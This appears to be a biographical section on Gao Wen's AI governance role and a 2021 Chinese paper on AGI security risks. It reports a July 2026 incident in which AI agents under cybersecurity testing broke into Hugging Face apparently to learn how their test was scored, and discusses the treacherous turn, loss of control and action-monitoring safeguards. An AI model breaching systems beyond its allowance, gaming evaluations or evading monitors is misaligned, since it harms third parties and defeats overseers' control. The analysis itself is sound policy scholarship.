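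## Advice and writing on AI risk and governance

On 31 October 2018, Gao lectured on AI to the Politburo, the group of about 25 people at the top of the Chinese Communist Party. He became director of PCL the same year. The fullest discussion of AI's dangers published under his name is a 2021 paper on which he was the last of seven authors.

### Channels of influence

Gao spoke at a Politburo study session in 2018, according to Xinhua, the state news agency. Xi Jinping, the Party's general secretary, chaired it. An outside expert leads the discussion at these sessions, and the choice of topic can signal what the leadership considers important, according to CSIS's *At the 20th collective study session of the CCP Politburo* (2025), a translation by a Washington think tank. Xinhua's report, in DigiChina's *Translation* (2018), records only that Gao explained the subject and offered "opinions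 and suggestions", but does not describe them.

The rest of the report covers Xi's speech, in which he said that AI had a "lead goose" effect, pulling other technologies and industries along behind it, and that he wanted China to have AI's core technologies firmly in its own hands. He also called for work on AI's potential risks and for AI to be "secure, reliable, and controllable". The report doesn't link any of these points to Gao's lecture, and the government had published its national AI plan more than a year earlier. DigiChina also quotes the scholar Yiyi Lu, who wrote that study sessions help leaders build consensus, send signals to lower officials and improve their own image. The invitation is good evidence that the leadership trusted Gao to explain AI, but it does little to show that he changed its policy.

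The next Politburo session on AI was on 25 April 2025, according to CSET's *At the 20th Collective Study Session of the CCP Central Committee Politburo* (2025). Zheng Nanning of Xi'an Jiaotong University gave the lecture there, so Gao's role in 2018 was not a standing appointment.

He could advise the government more regularly through the New Generation AI Strategic Advisory Committee, which the government set up in 2018 to help carry out the plan he had helped draft. He is also a deputy to the 14th National People's Congress, the national legislature, whose term began in 2023. The congress has almost 3,000 deputies, meets in full once a year and almost never rejects what the leadership proposes. Deputies can submit proposals and speak in group meetings, but individually they have little power over legislation. The seat is probably most useful to Gao for publicity, since reporters seek out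 well-known deputies during the annual session.

In May 2023 the Greater Bay Area Science Forum also listed him as chairman of the New Generation Artificial Intelligence Industry Technology Innovation Strategic Alliance (AITISA). An industry alliance can bring companies and laboratories together on joint projects and voluntary standards, much as the AVS group did for video, but it cannot regulate them.

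### The 2021 paper and Gao's part in it

In *Technical Countermeasures for Security Risks of Artificial General Intelligence*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2021) discuss the dangers of AI able to handle the whole range of intellectual tasks. They use "artificial general intelligence" (AGI) to translate a Chinese term that literally means "strong AI". They conclude that an "intelligence explosion", a rapid and self-reinforcing growth in AI's abilities, would by default end in catastrophe.

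The paper came out of a consulting project for the Chinese Academy of Engineering. The project's title pairs AI security with development that is *zizhu kekong*, or "self-reliant and controllable". Here "controllable" refers to China's control over its own technology, whereas the paper is mostly about people's control over AI. Gao's later statements use the word in both senses, so readers can easily mistake a remark about Chinese chips for one about AI safety.

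In computing, the last place in a list of authors often goes to a senior researcher, who may have shaped the work closely or supervised it from a distance. The paper does not specify who wrote what. Its references suggest that many of the ideas came from the sixth author, Huang Tiejun, since four of the 23 are to his work and none is to Gao's. Huang also studies computers modelled on the brain, which is the route to AGI that the paper recommends. Gao put his name to the paper's conclusions, but its sentences cannot fairly be quoted as his own words.

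### Three sources of danger

Liu and colleagues begin with models that people cannot interpret, such as a hypothetical system that diagnoses patients without showing which facts it used. Doctors could measure how often it was right, but they could not tell whether something irrelevant had affected a particular diagnosis.

The paper also discusses unreliable algorithms and hardware, using ordinary engineering failures as examples. A European rocket launch failed because a number was too long for the hardware. On Wall Street, a false assumption contributed to the "flash crash", which the paper says cost more than a trillion dollars, although most share prices recovered the same day. The paper predicts that hackers will attack AGI too once it is in wide use.

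The last source of risk is "autonomous consciousness" that people cannot control. The authors argue that designers can control the first version of an AGI, but that it may then write its own rules for further development. Each version could improve the next faster than people could, until the system was far beyond human understanding. It is also unclear whether the law should treat a conscious AGI as a subject in its own right or as property.

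### Consciousness and loss of control

Liu and colleagues treat consciousness as part of the danger. They see no need to worry while AI is weak and controllable, but they think its obedience becomes doubtful once it surpasses people and is conscious like them. The argument about self-improvement, however, does not require consciousness, since any program that can improve itself and whose goal differs from the one its designers intended could escape their control.

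An incident in July 2026 counts against that view. While OpenAI was testing their cybersecurity skills, AI agents, which are programs that carry out long tasks on their own, broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. According to METR, an independent evaluator that investigated the incident, the agents seemed to have done this mainly to learn how the test was scored.

That motive explains the attack without appealing to consciousness. The agents had a goal and the skill to pursue it, and the barriers around them failed. The incident was far smaller than the catastrophe in the paper and does not prove that such a catastrophe will happen. But it shows that AI can evade its developers' control before it surpasses people at everything. Liu and colleagues thought there was little to fear before that point.

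The Chinese phrase can also suggest a will of one's own, and the warning holds up much better if the authors meant only that a system might set its own course. They probably meant more, because they also write that AGI might become a "machine with a soul".

### Interpretability since 2021

The paper's discussion of interpretability, or how well people can understand why a model produces its outputs, has remained more relevant. Liu and colleagues noted in 2021 that researchers had no complete and generally accepted theory of deep learning, the method behind modern AI. They wanted mathematicians to work on one and researchers to establish what each component of a model contributes.

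The interpretability team at Anthropic, an American AI company, has found it difficult to fully explain a model's mechanisms, according to team member Jack Lindsey. The team has had more success translating a model's internal activity into text. Anthropic already runs monitors that build on such tools, but the team does not think them reliable enough to be a primary safeguard.

Partial insight can therefore be useful, a point missing from the example of the diagnostic system. Doctors also prescribe some drugs whose workings nobody fully understands, because trials show they help. Such evidence is sound as long as future patients resemble those in the trial. It is much less reassuring for an AGI that might behave well in tests and differently once it had more power.

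### Assessing the risk

Liu and colleagues make a similar point in their scheme for assessing an AGI's capability, motivation and behaviour. They treat behaviour as a principal-agent problem, like that of an owner who cannot watch everything a hired manager does. They argue that because an AGI could devise its own strategies, its behaviour early in development would not show whether it would be reliable later.

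On capability, the paper borrows an image from the roboticist Hans Moravec, in which tasks form a landscape, height stands for difficulty, and a rising sea covers the tasks computers can already do. The critical point comes when computers can design AI themselves. On motivation, the paper discusses the "treacherous turn", the philosopher Nick Bostrom's term for a system that cooperates while it is weak and turns against people once it is strong. It also discusses how countries can avoid an arms race in AI weapons and how to stop AI from worsening inequality.

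The paper calls this an assessment system, but it gives a laboratory no tests to run and no thresholds at which to stop, so it is more useful as a list of questions.

### Safeguards in research and use

The most specific safeguard for the research stage divides an AGI into two networks, one that holds its values and one that acts. Liu and colleagues think the value network would be too complex to constrain directly, so they would attach explicit rules to the action network and check every action. A separate monitor would follow the sequence of actions and interrupt the AGI if it departed from acceptable values. The monitor is important because a harmful plan can consist of steps that each look harmless. But it would have to detect harmful plans made by a system that Liu and colleagues assume might be far more intelligent than the people who built the monitor.

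Some of the paper's other proposals would do more for AI development than for safety. The paper calls for standards for model design, training methods, datasets and security. It supports standard designs and training methods largely because chips could then run models faster and engineers could move them more easily between machines. It also recommends research into "learning to learn", partly so that AGI can develop consciousness as people do. It does not resolve the contradiction between this goal and its aim of preventing uncontrollable consciousness, among other dangers.

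For AI already in use, they call for better detection of faked videos, checks on software from outside suppliers, and safety measures from the start of the design process. They cite a serious accident in which an airliner's autopilot was faulty and the crew could not switch to manual control.

For AGI they take four ways of choosing a system's motives from Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*:

- Direct specification means writing down rules or goals. Rules leave terms such as "harm" undefined, and a system told to make people smile might simply stimulate their facial muscles.
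- Domesticity means giving a system modest aims, so that it limits its own activities.
- Augmentation means starting with an agent that already has good motives and making it more capable, although its motives may not survive the change.
- Indirect normativity means specifying a procedure by which the AI works out the right standards for itself.

They then consider how to give AGI human values. A program could generate rules at random and keep those that score well, or an agent could acquire values through rewards as it learns. But the authors suspect that copying human values would require simulating a whole brain, because those values evolved over a long time and suit the human brain. This part of the paper is closer to a summary of Bostrom than a new plan.

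Finally, they propose international cooperation and training more specialists, especially within China. They want to pool the scientific strength of all humanity, and they recommend that China consider a declaration on AI cooperation by 25 European countries. They also openly criticize their own country, writing that Chinese researchers and companies concentrate on developing AI and rarely pay attention to AGI safety.

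The 2021 paper does not suggest abandoning AGI. In a 2018 article in the China Computer Federation's magazine, the computer scientist Zhou Zhihua had advised against actively pursuing it. A month later, Huang argued in the same magazine that nobody could halt the evolution of intelligence. Gao was the federation's president at the time. The paper acknowledges both positions but ends closer to Huang's, with a call to design a "controlled intelligence explosion".

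### Statements since 2023

Gao's later statements are less alarmed. In November 2023 ScienceNet, a Chinese science news site, ran a headline in which he said that ethics review protects the use of technology for good. In another headline that month, he discussed how AI changes people. His statement on ethics shows concern for safety, but it also supported the national measures on ethics review that the Ministry of Science and Technology and nine other bodies, including Gao's own academy, had published in October. The measures require institutions doing AI research in ethically sensitive areas to set up review committees, and they call for both promoting innovation and preventing risk.

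Gao set out his views on AI policy at much greater length in People's Daily, the Communist Party's newspaper, on 24 February 2025. In the article, which Laoyaoba reposted, he called AI a strategic high ground in the competition between great powers. Five of his six sets of recommendations concerned development and China's place in the world: core technologies and Chinese chips, a national computing network, open-source models, wider use in the economy, and international exchange.

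The sixth was about ethics and risk. Gao listed data security, algorithmic discrimination, privacy and intellectual property as problems, and called for research on how large models work and how to control their risks. He also wanted flexible governance that left enough room for development. He did not mention an intelligence explosion or an AI that might act against people.

Gao's 2025 article differs most from the 2021 paper on "strong AI". In 2021, Liu and colleagues treated it as a possible catastrophe and called for worldwide cooperation. In 2025, Gao wrote that whoever achieved the breakthrough first would hold the dominant position in future development. His technical expectations had changed too. Liu and colleagues had written that improvements to narrow AI's algorithms could not produce AGI on their own, and they looked to brain-like computers. Gao now described large models as the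 main route to AGI for the foreseeable future.

Some of the difference is due to the setting. The subtitle of the newspaper article presents it as an explanation of Xi's remarks on AI, and Gao quoted the "lead goose" phrase from the 2018 session where he had lectured. ScienceNet used the same phrase in a headline about him in March 2025, while the congress was meeting. The newspaper article also became Party study material. Beijing Institute of Technology's *5月份全校师生理论学习指南* (2025), a monthly guide for staff and students, listed it first among the optional readings, after a compulsory list made up mostly of Xi's speeches and activities. Because the article was meant to explain Xi's remarks, it shows what Gao was willing to support in public but is poor evidence of any doubts he had.

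At the congress in March 2026, Gao discussed AI agents. An open-source agent with a red lobster as its icon had become so popular that, he said, people were afraid of missing out on "raising the lobster". Economic Daily's *Balancing AI Innovation and Governance* (2026) reported that he wanted both technical norms and ethical constraints for agents. He opposed both leaving new technology unchecked and stifling it with too much regulation. His statement on safety was timely, coming four months before the attack on Hugging Face, but he did not specify what the norms should require.

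He spoke in more detail about development at the same session. He proposed training models in large computing centres where electricity is cheap and putting smaller centres near users who need quick responses. He was also less strict about self-reliance than in 2025, when he had called for domestic replacements for foreign chips. He now wanted China to support its own technology while continuing to use mature foreign products in which it had already invested.

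Gao's September 2026 speech was about how China organises research. Besides the changes to funding, he wanted basic research to respond to practical needs and laboratory discoveries to reach mass production faster. He also called for a national system of computing clusters, scientific data and automated laboratories. Sun and Zheng reported that he wanted this to create a "self-reliant and controllable" system of innovation, using "controllable" in the national sense. Their short report doesn't mention AI risk, but that is weak evidence about his views on safety because the forum was about the use of AI in science.

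### Safety and development

These statements can be read as treating the two aims as compatible. Liu and colleagues call safety guarantees a precondition for putting AGI into use, and hospitals or factories are unlikely to rely on AI they cannot trust. Self-reliance can also help if it gives engineers access to designs that a foreign supplier would keep secret. Gao's comments on agents fit this reading, since he wanted both rapid adoption and rules. It also matches official policy, which Economic Daily describes as consistently giving equal priority to development and governance.

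The other reading is that development comes first. In the People's Daily article, Gao said that governance should leave room for development, but he did not call for delaying development until safeguards improve. In these later statements, he never names a kind of AI that China should not build or a test that a model must pass before its release. Even the 2021 paper, despite its warnings, is partly a programme for building AGI.

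How much Gao says about each aim does not settle the matter, because he runs a laboratory that builds computing clusters and often speaks at events about growth or research. A decision in which the aims conflicted, such as delaying a PCL model over a safety concern, would be better evidence, but no such case is publicly known. His statements alone give more support to the second reading, because since 2021 his proposals for chips, computing centres and research funding have been fairly specific, while his safety proposals have mostly been general principles.
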